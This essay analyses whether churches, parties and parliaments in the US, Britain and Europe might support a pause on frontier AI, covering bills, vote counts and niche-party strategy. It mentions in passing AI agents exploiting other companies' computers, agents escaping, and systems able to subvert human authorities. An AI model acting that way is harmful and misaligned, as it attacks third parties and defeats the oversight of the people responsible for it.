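### Whether churches care most about extinction

Such rules are also closer to what many churches want. Leo's concern is often for individual people AI has already harmed. In November 2025 he met Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after months of conversations with a chatbot, and in October he warned that giving machines legal personhood would leave people like her facing "a faceless entity". A pastor who cares about AI probably has parishioners who worry about their jobs or their children's phones, and few who have asked about superintelligence.

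Theology may add to the problem. A believer who is certain that AI can't think, or that God won't let a machine replace humanity, may find warnings about superintelligence hard to take seriously. But AI can be dangerous without a soul or any inner life. If it can find and exploit weaknesses in other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did, the damage doesn't depend on whether it understands what it is doing. A Catholic can therefore accept everything in *Antiqua et Nova* about the nature of machines and still want to stop building stronger ones.

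Leo himself takes extinction seriously, so the doubt is mostly about priorities. He has also left himself room to avoid taking a position on a pause. In a passage of the encyclical that 24 Chasa quotes, he wrote that the Church does not claim to offer a definitive opinion on many concrete questions and welcomes debate among experts. Whether to stop training above a given level of capability is such a question, and experts disagree about it.

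Leo's next major statement will be his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2027. The theme is "Disarming Technology, Serving Peace: Politics as Preventive Responsibility", according to ICN's *60th World Day of Peace theme*. Pause campaigners also want governments to act before a dangerous model exists, so "preventive responsibility" could describe their case well. But when Leo spoke about threats to peace in November, the AI danger he named was the military's growing use of machines to make life-and-death decisions, according to Interris' *Leone XIV*. Governments could prevent that use and still let companies build superintelligence.

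## Can left and right pass AI restrictions together?

Steve Bannon and some of the clergy who worry about AI have signed the same *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. The more than 100,000 signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed.

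The statement is one sentence with a short preamble, so rivals had little to disagree about. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a higher threshold than the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Companies could keep improving today's models until they approached that threshold. The statement also does not specify who would enforce the prohibition.

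### The Pro-Human Assembly

In early January 2026, about 90 political, church and union leaders met in secret at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in, and the group included both progressives who had drafted Sanders to run for president and Trump-supporting commentators.

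The Future of Life Institute published the result in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has more than 30 principles on subjects such as human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability (AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026)). Bannon and Rice both signed again. AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies* lists three of the declaration's firmer demands: criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause harm, compulsory shutdown mechanisms, and a ban on superintelligence until there is consensus on safety. The first two are safety rules, and none of the three is a pause.

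Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that in the institute's own poll of 1,004 likely voters, more than eight in ten backed human oversight and wanted companies held accountable. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements. Few people are likely to choose the one against human oversight, so the poll probably makes agreement look deeper than it is.

On 15 September the institute brought the coalition to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event to persuade Congress to act faster. It drew religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders and Bannon both spoke, but separately, WYSO reports.

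### What Sanders and Bannon agree on

Süddeutsche Zeitung's *The Only Thing Capable of Uniting Bernie and Bannon* (2026) attributes the alliance between Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to a shared enemy, a small group of technology billionaires who make decisions for everyone else. According to Democracy Now!'s *Bernie Sanders y Steve Bannon encabezan una “Asamblea Pro-Humanos”* (2026), Sanders told the assembly that the public had had almost no say in the AI revolution and that Congress had failed under both parties. He also called Trump's ignorance of the subject embarrassing, which is unlikely to win over Republicans in Congress.

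| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Pause until a new department has written rules | Regulate it and slow it down, without halting American companies |
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Signed the call for a conditional ban |
| China | Treaty with Xi to pause together | Cut off technology and expel Chinese staff |
| Regulator | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Agency like the Atomic Energy Commission |

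The left and right could agree on a strong regulator, penalties for companies, export controls and, in principle, a ban on superintelligence, but they disagree about the pause itself. In a release reprinted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just "ease up on the gas pedal", while Bannon more or less proposes easing up.

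Policy toward China would divide them further. Scripps News reports that Sanders compares the treaty he wants to the arms talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. Bannon wants to cripple Chinese AI, and Xi would have little reason to sign a treaty with a government trying to do that.

The coalition has not produced a Republican sponsor for the Sanders–Casar bill. Crowell & Moring names another Democrat, Ro Khanna, as a cosponsor. The firm reports that William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, also called for a pause on AI development.

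### Four cross-party proposals

Members of Congress from both parties have worked together on milder measures. None of the four main ones has become law, and the three that members have introduced will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has the strictest everyday requirements of the four proposals. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing it, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so a company could cooperate fully, get alarming results and release the model anyway. The department would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. This provision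 comes closer to addressing a ban than anything in the other three proposals, though it would require only a plan.

Until a system causes harm, Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require little more than a working off switch. A federal order would then shut down that one company's system, whereas a pause would stop all the leading companies beforehand. Lieu plans to push the bill again in the new Congress.

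Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has lighter routine duties, which grow with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The duties include publishing information about models, reporting incidents and paying for independent audits. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, WLRN reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations, the same as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

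In an emergency, however, the FRONTIER Act goes further than the kill-switch bill. If the commerce secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", he could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model. He could act before an incident and against a model that had not been released. Orders against every leading company at once would amount to a pause, at least for a while.

The commerce secretary works for the president, so Trump's administration would be unlikely to use the power that way. But the law would still be in force in 2029, and a president who took the risk of extinction seriously could then stop a dangerous training run without asking Congress. That gives pause campaigners a good reason to care about the bill, even though it wouldn't itself impose a pause.

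The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating the mildest proposal. It would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, though nobody had settled what "reasonable"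 meant.

Two disputes held up the talks. Thune's text let companies choose whether to test models before release, while Democrats wanted testing to be compulsory. Maria Cantwell also wanted to give the Commerce Department the power to write rules, which Thune feared would make the executive too strong (Kight 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

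The election has given Democrats more leverage in both disputes because they will control the committees. They may get compulsory testing, but a version strict enough for Cantwell would still need Republican support. Neither side is proposing anything that would stop a company from training a stronger model, as long as the model passed its tests.

### The votes in 2027

Democrats held 260 House seats and Republicans 173 on 4 December, after a recount in Minnesota left the Democrat 317 votes ahead (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The table assumes every member votes and Democrats lose both runoffs.

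| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None, with 42 votes to spare |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate, with Vice President Vance opposed | 51 | 56 | None, with 5 votes to spare |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

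If Democrats won both runoffs, they would need only 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Absences also lower the number of votes needed, because an override takes two-thirds of the members who vote. If four Republican senators missed the vote, 64 votes would be enough, so Democrats would need eight Republicans instead of 11.

Each Democrat who votes against an override has to be replaced by a Republican, so if *d* Democrats defect, an override takes 11 + *d* Republicans in the Senate and 30 + *d* in the House. Ten Democratic defections in the Senate, which are easy to imagine on a pause, would raise the number to 21 of the 44 Republicans. If the roughly 100 members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus were the only House Democrats to support a pause, overriding a veto would take about 190 Republicans, more than the 173 in the House.

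Congress seems somewhat more likely to override a veto of a narrower bill. At least 26 Republican senators voted in November to advance Capito's bill on permitting and electricity costs, more than twice as many Republicans as an override would need. But Republicans who support a bill don't always vote to override a veto of it. In December 2025 Trump vetoed a bill to help finish a Colorado water pipeline. Both chambers had passed the bill without a recorded vote against it, but only about 35 House Republicans voted to override the veto. That was too few at the time, though it would be enough in 2027 if every Democrat joined them.

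A deal with Trump may be easier than overriding his veto. Thune told Kight that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and would prefer companies to devise them. *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, by Shutt and Figueroa, reports that Trump expects to veto the Democrats' first bills and then start bargaining. Through such bargaining, safety rules could become law with four Republican senators' votes and Trump's signature, but he would have to abandon his argument about China to sign a pause.

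### Ways around the obstacles

Lawmakers often attach a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass. They often choose the annual defense bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. This year, lawmakers want to use it for chip controls, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. A measure attached this way can survive a veto. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of the defense bill, in the winter of 2020–21.

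Attaching an AI restriction to the defense bill works when members would rather accept the restriction than lose the bill. An audit requirement could meet that test. A pause would make AI the main dispute over the bill, and party leaders would probably drop the pause to pass the rest.

Democrats could also refuse to fund the government until Trump agreed to a pause. In autumn 2025 their senators held out for 43 days to save health insurance tax credits, a much more popular cause, but the government reopened without the credits.

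Reconciliation avoids the filibuster, but under the Senate's Byrd rule any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the rules, advised that a $15 minimum wage violated it. Cruz partly got around the rule in 2025 by making federal money conditional on a state's promise not to regulate AI. Democrats could similarly offer a tax break only to companies that accept independent audits. But a company could avoid the audits by declining the tax break and keep training, so this approach is of little use for a pause.

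Senate Democrats may also weaken or abolish the filibuster. Schumer said after his reelection as leader that the caucus would begin discussing it soon. A simple majority can change how the Senate applies its rules, so he could lose five of his 56 members and still succeed. Two Democrats, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, blocked a change in 2022, but both have since left the Senate. Even without the filibuster, Trump could veto any bill that passed. For a pause, the change would matter mainly after 2029, when a Democratic president could sign a bill passed without Republican votes.

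### When opposite wings pass laws

Support from both parties has often not been enough to pass AI laws. Hickok and Rotenberg list bipartisan bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data that failed when Schumer last led the Senate majority.

*Pivotal Politics* (Krehbiel, 1998) offers a good explanation for why a coalition of opposites struggles. If senators are lined up from most to least supportive of a proposal, its fate depends on the 60th senator, or the 67th if the president objects. Hawley's enthusiasm for AI rules therefore counts as one vote, and when all the Democrats are in favor, the fourth most willing Republican decides whether a filibuster ends.

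Legislators on the far left and far right do vote together, but often only to oppose a bill. JBrandon Duck-Mayr and Jacob Montgomery showed in *Ends Against the Middle* (2023) that standard statistical methods made Ocasio-Cortez and her allies look moderate because they sometimes joined Republicans in opposing Democratic bills. The left considered those bills too weak and the right considered them too strong, so any change that pleased one side would have displeased the other. The FRONTIER Act could face the same opposition from both sides if progressives held out for a pause while conservatives rejected a new regulator.

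Some alliances of left and right have still produced laws, and Sanders led one of them. In 2010 he took up the libertarian Republican Ron Paul's demand for a full audit of the Federal Reserve. The Senate rejected a full audit by 62 to 37 but accepted Sanders's compromise, a single audit of the Fed's emergency lending, by 96 to 0. The compromise became law as part of that year's financial reform.

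The campaign against mass surveillance also succeeded only after it accepted a compromise. In July 2013 the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment by Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later, the law behind the program was about to expire and a court had ruled that it didn't authorize bulk collection. Congress then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the government's bulk collection but left the records with phone companies. Amash voted against it because he thought it was too weak.

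Presidents can defeat these alliances when they care enough. In 2019 Sanders and Mike Lee, a conservative from Utah, got both chambers to pass a resolution ending American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate voted 53 to 45 to override him, well short of the two-thirds needed. But in November 2025 Trump gave way to another left-right pair, Khanna and the Kentucky Republican Thomas Massie, who wanted the government to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. They forced a House vote with the signatures of every Democrat and only four Republicans. Trump dropped his opposition once he was clearly going to lose, the House passed the bill 427 to 1, and he signed it.

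Khanna and Massie made one simple demand, and voting against it looked like supporting a cover-up. A law requiring AI companies to publish their test results and report every escape or break-in might have the same advantages. But a pause would require Congress to choose a capability threshold, set conditions for restarting and trust somebody to enforce them, and each wing could withdraw its support over any of these decisions.

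The surveillance campaign also had a deadline, because supporters of the program would lose it if Congress did nothing. AI companies face no comparable deadline, since they can keep training models if Congress does nothing. But many of them want Congress to give them relief from state laws, so the coalition has something to trade. Trahan's rewrite offers much less relief than her original bill did. The companies might accept audits and incident reports in return for a single national standard. A pause would be a bad trade for them, because the state laws they complain about still let them build stronger models.

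## Is there a party home for the demand outside the United States?

An AI pause in the United States would need Republican senators' votes and Trump's signature, but in Britain a governing party with a majority could enact one alone. It controls the House of Commons timetable, and nobody can filibuster or veto its bills. The House of Lords can delay most of them for about a year but can't block them for good. The governing party could therefore pass a law to restrain AI quickly if it wanted one, or ignore every other party in Parliament if it didn't.

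### Labour's promise and Burnham's principles

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised safety rules, in the form of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's government never introduced a bill to create them. In *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, a critique from the party's left, Hansen blames a turn toward deregulation that suited American technology companies. For a separate bill that began in the House of Lords, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only a first reading, a formality without debate.

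Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. At the Labour conference that autumn, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the power and data centers to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without a license, but a developer who pays for licenses or trains abroad faces little risk of such lawsuits.

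Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a ban there would do the country little harm but would also prevent very little. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company can train models elsewhere.

Burnham has since become more worried. AI was "largely peripheral" for him when he took office, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute wrote of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns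 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

That sentence is close to the campaigners' argument for a pause, but Burnham drew a milder conclusion. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which he gives four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but a company could do everything he asked and keep training stronger models.

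The opposition parties haven't made a pause their policy either. The Conservatives created the institute under Rishi Sunak, who hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 but said he would not rush to regulate. The Liberal Democrats and the Greens both asked for safety rules in their 2024 manifestos. The Liberal Democrats wanted a regulatory framework covering the whole economy, and the Greens wanted a "precautionary" approach to AI's harms.

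### What British parliamentarians have signed

The London group ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff did the work, and roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The post comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI, so its praise deserves more caution than its count. Fortune (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" in late July.

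The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It credits specialized AI with boosting growth, innovation and public services, but warns that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It says Britain can secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The signatories have therefore endorsed a warning about superintelligence and a demand for binding regulation, but not a ban or a pause.

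In May, the names on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* included 44 members of the House of Commons. The table groups them by the party they represented at the 2024 election and leaves out two from Northern Ireland.

| Party | MPs who signed | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green Party | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalists) | 4 | 4 |
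| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 |

Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024 has signed. Labour supplied more signatories than all the other parties together, but only 6% of its MPs have signed, and several of them, such as John McDonnell, are veterans of the party's left who often disagree with its leaders.

A smaller group has gone further. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham in a letter to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the pledge, although the pledge has more signatures.

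According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. As under the Sanders–Casar bill, such a system wouldn't have to outperform people at most tasks. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building one. Depending on how strict the minister was, the government could use that power to halt some frontier training or might only ask for reports.

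The government refused to support the bill but said it was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the main debate for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Sobel presented the bill as a way to make the government face the threat.

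He had also drafted an amendment in March that would have let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs sponsored it. The government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Plaid Cymru has given the cause its most prominent platform. Ben Lake, a Plaid MP, wanted binding rules, restrictions on developing superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). He was due to open the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber on 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). But Plaid runs candidates only in Wales, which has 32 of the 650 seats, so it cannot form a British government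 on its own.

Other British campaigns show how little signatures can achieve by themselves. Zero Hour, which wants a stricter climate and nature law, has signed up 246 parliamentarians since 2020 without getting its bill passed. Friends of the Earth did get a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, after 412 MPs signed a motion in its favor, but competition between the parties also helped. In September 2006 the Conservative leader, David Cameron, called for a climate bill as part of his effort to change his party's image, and the Labour government promised one two months later. ControlAI has only three Conservative MPs on its list, so it is far from prompting similar competition.

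AI companies also have far better access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

ControlAI's campaigns elsewhere are at an earlier stage. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, which led to several hearings. The German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for an international ban on superintelligence, which is a stronger demand than the British pledge makes, but it lists only one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. One sentence in it still refers to what "Canada" should negotiate, so the campaigners evidently copied the text from the Canadian campaign.

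### The European Parliament and competitiveness

The European Union has the binding law that Labour promised. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the center-right, the center-left, liberals and Greens. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this group. It bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, but sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

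In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, from several party groups, replied to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They shared its worry about the speed of AI development but found some of its language alarmist, and they asked for a world summit instead of a pause.

The Act almost lost its rules for powerful models because some governments worried about competitiveness. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris company trying to catch up with OpenAI. Parliament's negotiators kept binding duties in the final text, though lighter ones than they had wanted.

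The pressure grew after Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind and that rules like the AI Act added to the burden on its companies. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. A package it proposed that November postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The duties on the most powerful models had already taken effect in August 2025. Concern about competitiveness has therefore weakened the rules on frontier AI less than other AI rules, but it has also left European politicians arguing about how many rules to relax, which makes it harder to propose a pause.

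The 2024 European Parliament election made a stricter law harder to pass. The center-left, the Greens and the Left started the new term with 235 of the 720 seats, or 312 with the liberals, short of the 361 needed for a majority. The center-right European People's Party, which wants simpler rules for business, could reach 375 with the three groups to its right. The Greens have defended the AI Act against delays and asked for tighter limits on surveillance, but they haven't made a pause their policy. Members of Parliament also can't propose laws, which only the Commission can do.

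### What happens when a small party enters

If no large party takes up the demand, campaigners could found a niche party, one that competes on one or a few issues outside the main economic division between parties. No party founded to restrain AI won a seat at the 2024 European election or at the most recent general elections in Britain (2024), Germany (2025) and the Netherlands (2025). Team Mirai, a party that Japanese technologists built around AI, won a seat in Japan's upper house in 2025, but it wants government to use more AI.

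The political scientist Bonnie Meguid studied how large parties respond to such rivals in *Party Competition between Unequals* (2008), which covers green, radical-right and regional parties in Western Europe. A large party can ignore the newcomer, oppose it or adopt its position. Each choice affects where the parties stand, how important voters think the issue is and which party they associate with it.

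| Large party's response | Effect on voters | Small party's vote | Prospects for its demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The issue seems unimportant | Falls | Poor |
| Oppose | The issue seems important, and the small party owns it | Rises | Poor at first, better if the party grows |
| Adopt | A party that can govern offers much the same thing | Falls | Good, if the large party keeps its word |

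Opposition from established parties can help a new party by publicizing its issue. Meguid argues that France's Socialists attacked the radical-right National Front partly because its growth cost their center-right opponents votes. In Britain, by contrast, both main parties began to sound greener after the Green Party won about 15% of the vote at the 1989 European election. The Greens' share fell to 0.5% at the 1992 general election, although their internal quarrels also contributed to the fall.

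When a larger party adopts a small party's policy, the small party suffers but its cause often benefits. Campaigners who founded an AI party would have to accept losing its voters to Labour or the Christian Democrats, which may be difficult after years spent building it. They would also have to check whether the larger party had adopted a pause or something weaker. If Burnham responded to a rising pause party by promising independent audits, he could win back many of its voters without agreeing to a pause.

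Later research casts doubt on parts of this account. In *Does Accommodation Work?* (2023), Werner Krause, Denis Cohen and Tarik Abou-Chadi found no evidence that large parties reduce the radical right's vote by adopting its positions. Abou-Chadi had earlier found that large parties became tougher on immigration when the radical right did well, but talked less about the environment when Greens did well, because voters already saw it as the Greens' issue. Like the Greens, a successful AI party could give other politicians less reason to talk about its issue.

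### The votes needed for one seat

The electoral system decides how large a niche party must be to survive. The Dutch House of Representatives has 150 seats and treats the whole country as one district. A party has to win one full seat's share of the vote, which at the election of October 2025 was

10.57 million valid votes ÷ 150 ≈ 70,500 votes, or 0.67%

Germany requires 5% of the national vote. (A party can also qualify by winning three local districts, and parties of national minorities are exempt.) At the election of February 2025 that came to

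49.65 million valid votes × 0.05 ≈ 2.48 million votes

A new party therefore needs about 35 times as many votes in Germany as in the Netherlands, because the electorate is 4.7 times as large and the threshold is 7.5 times as high. The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a left-wing party that also wanted tighter immigration rules, won 4.98% in 2025 and missed the threshold by fewer than 10,000 votes. It got no seats, whereas the same share would have won about seven in the Netherlands.

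Britain doesn't require a party to win a minimum share of the national vote, but a candidate must finish first in her district to win a seat. In 2015 the UK Independence Party, which wanted Britain to leave the European Union, won 3.9 million votes and one seat. Each candidate pays a £500 deposit and loses it if she gets less than 5% of the vote. If a party with 2% support in every district contested all 650 seats, it would win none and lose £325,000 in deposits.

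### The Party for the Animals and the Pirates

Two kinds of niche party in Europe have won seats in parliaments with demands that larger parties had neglected. The Dutch Party for the Animals, founded in 2002, wants to end factory farming and other uses of animals that harm them. The Pirate parties, which began in Sweden in 2006, wanted freer file sharing, weaker copyright and more privacy online.

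| Party | Best result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Party for the Animals (Netherlands) | 3.8%, 6 seats (2021) | 2.1%, 3 seats (2025) |
| Swedish Pirates, European Parliament | 7.1%, 2 seats (2009) | 2.2%, none (2014) |
| German Pirates, federal elections | 2.2%, none (2013) | 0.4%, none (2017) |
| Icelandic Pirates | 14.5%, 10 seats (2016) | 3.0%, none (2024) |
| Czech Pirates | 10.8%, 22 seats (2017) | 9.0%, 18 seats (2025) |

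The Party for the Animals has never reached 4% at a general election, but it has held seats in the Dutch parliament since 2006, when it won two with 1.8% of the vote. The German Pirates' 2.2% would have won about three seats under Dutch rules. Germany's animal protection party got about 480,000 votes in 2025, more than twice as many as the Dutch party, but won no seats. The Dutch party has therefore lasted largely because a seat in the Dutch parliament requires such a small share of the vote.

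But the threshold can't explain the Swedish or Icelandic collapse. Sweden's Pirates owed their breakthrough to the conviction of the founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay two months before the vote. Legal streaming services then removed much of the grievance. Germany's Pirates entered four state parliaments in 2011 and 2012 but quarreled in public and often had no position on other subjects.

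The German Pirates didn't recover even when their own issue was in the news. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting personal data on an enormous scale, but the Pirates won only 2.2% of the vote in that September's federal election. Someone could be furious about surveillance and still trust a larger party to deal with it, or choose a party for its pension policy instead.

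The parties that survived built broader platforms. The Party for the Animals connects factory farming to climate, nature and an economy that depends on constant growth, so its supporters can tell how it will vote on most issues. Many of them also act on their beliefs every day through what they eat. The Czech Pirates became a liberal anti-corruption party, governed Prague and joined a national coalition in 2021. But as they talked more about housing and honest government, their success became weaker evidence of demand for copyright reform.

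Neither kind of party changed much law by itself. In 2011 the Dutch House voted 116 to 30 for a bill by Marianne Thieme, the animal party's leader, to ban slaughter without stunning, but the Senate rejected it the next year. A ban on mink farming did become law, but two larger left-wing parties wrote it. Simon Otjes, a Dutch political scientist, found that established parties paid more attention to animals once the animal party was in parliament, which is probably the animal party's main achievement.

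The Pirates' cause won in July 2012, when the European Parliament rejected ACTA, an international agreement against counterfeiting and piracy, by 478 votes to 39. The Pirates held only two seats, so street protests and other parties' votes must have mattered far more. In 2019 the Parliament passed a copyright law that Julia Reda, the German Pirates' only MEP, had spent years fighting.

### A new party or an existing one

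An AI party would probably start out more like the Pirates. Escaped agents and resignations have brought the subject to voters' attention, and few people have a daily habit that reminds them of superintelligence, the way avoiding meat reminds vegetarians of farms. Unlike the grievance over file sharing, the one over AI is unlikely to fade while companies keep releasing stronger models. But a party that wanted to last would still need policies on housing and taxes, and each policy would drive away some people who had joined only to stop superintelligence.

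The Netherlands is a reasonable place to try, though even there the 0.67% of the vote needed for a seat would be hard to win. If AI and data centers were the top issue for as few Dutch voters as American ones (under 1%), at least two in three of those voters would have to choose the new party, including those who mainly dislike data centers. A single member of the 150-seat chamber could question ministers and propose motions, but would need the votes of 75 other members to pass anything.

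Existing parties have seats, staff and voters, and the Greens are the obvious choice among them because they are used to asking governments to act before a danger is certain. All four British Greens elected in 2024 signed ControlAI's statement, which calls for binding rules, so a campaigner would next need to persuade them to support a pause. But Greens have many older commitments, and in a coalition negotiation they would almost certainly choose a cleaner electricity grid over a halt to frontier AI if they could win only one.

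In Britain, winning over Labour is worth more than either course, since Burnham could decide to give Sobel's bill the parliamentary time it needs. A new party could still influence him by threatening Labour's seats. The UK Independence Party (UKIP) had never won a seat at a general election when Cameron promised a referendum on leaving the European Union in January 2013. He promised it because many of his own MPs wanted one and UKIP was taking Conservative votes. UKIP was polling at around 10% at the time, about 15 times the share of the vote a party needs for a seat in the Netherlands.

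## How far do political opportunities explain the movement's size?

The largest marches for an AI pause have drawn only a few hundred people, far too few to alarm a prime minister the way UKIP did. If the campaigns are small because powerful people have given them few openings, they should have grown when openings appeared. Several appeared in September 2026, when company heads asked for slower progress, AI researchers warned of extinction, and two members of Congress introduced a bill for a pause.

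### Where protest should be most common

The political scientist Peter Eisinger published the first well-known test of this idea, *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities*, in 1973. He collected newspaper reports of 120 protests in 43 cities over six months of 1968 and compared them with how open each city's government was. Protest was most common in cities whose governments were open in some ways and closed in others. Eisinger reasoned that people with no access expect little from protest and may fear punishment, while people with good access have easier ways to get what they want.

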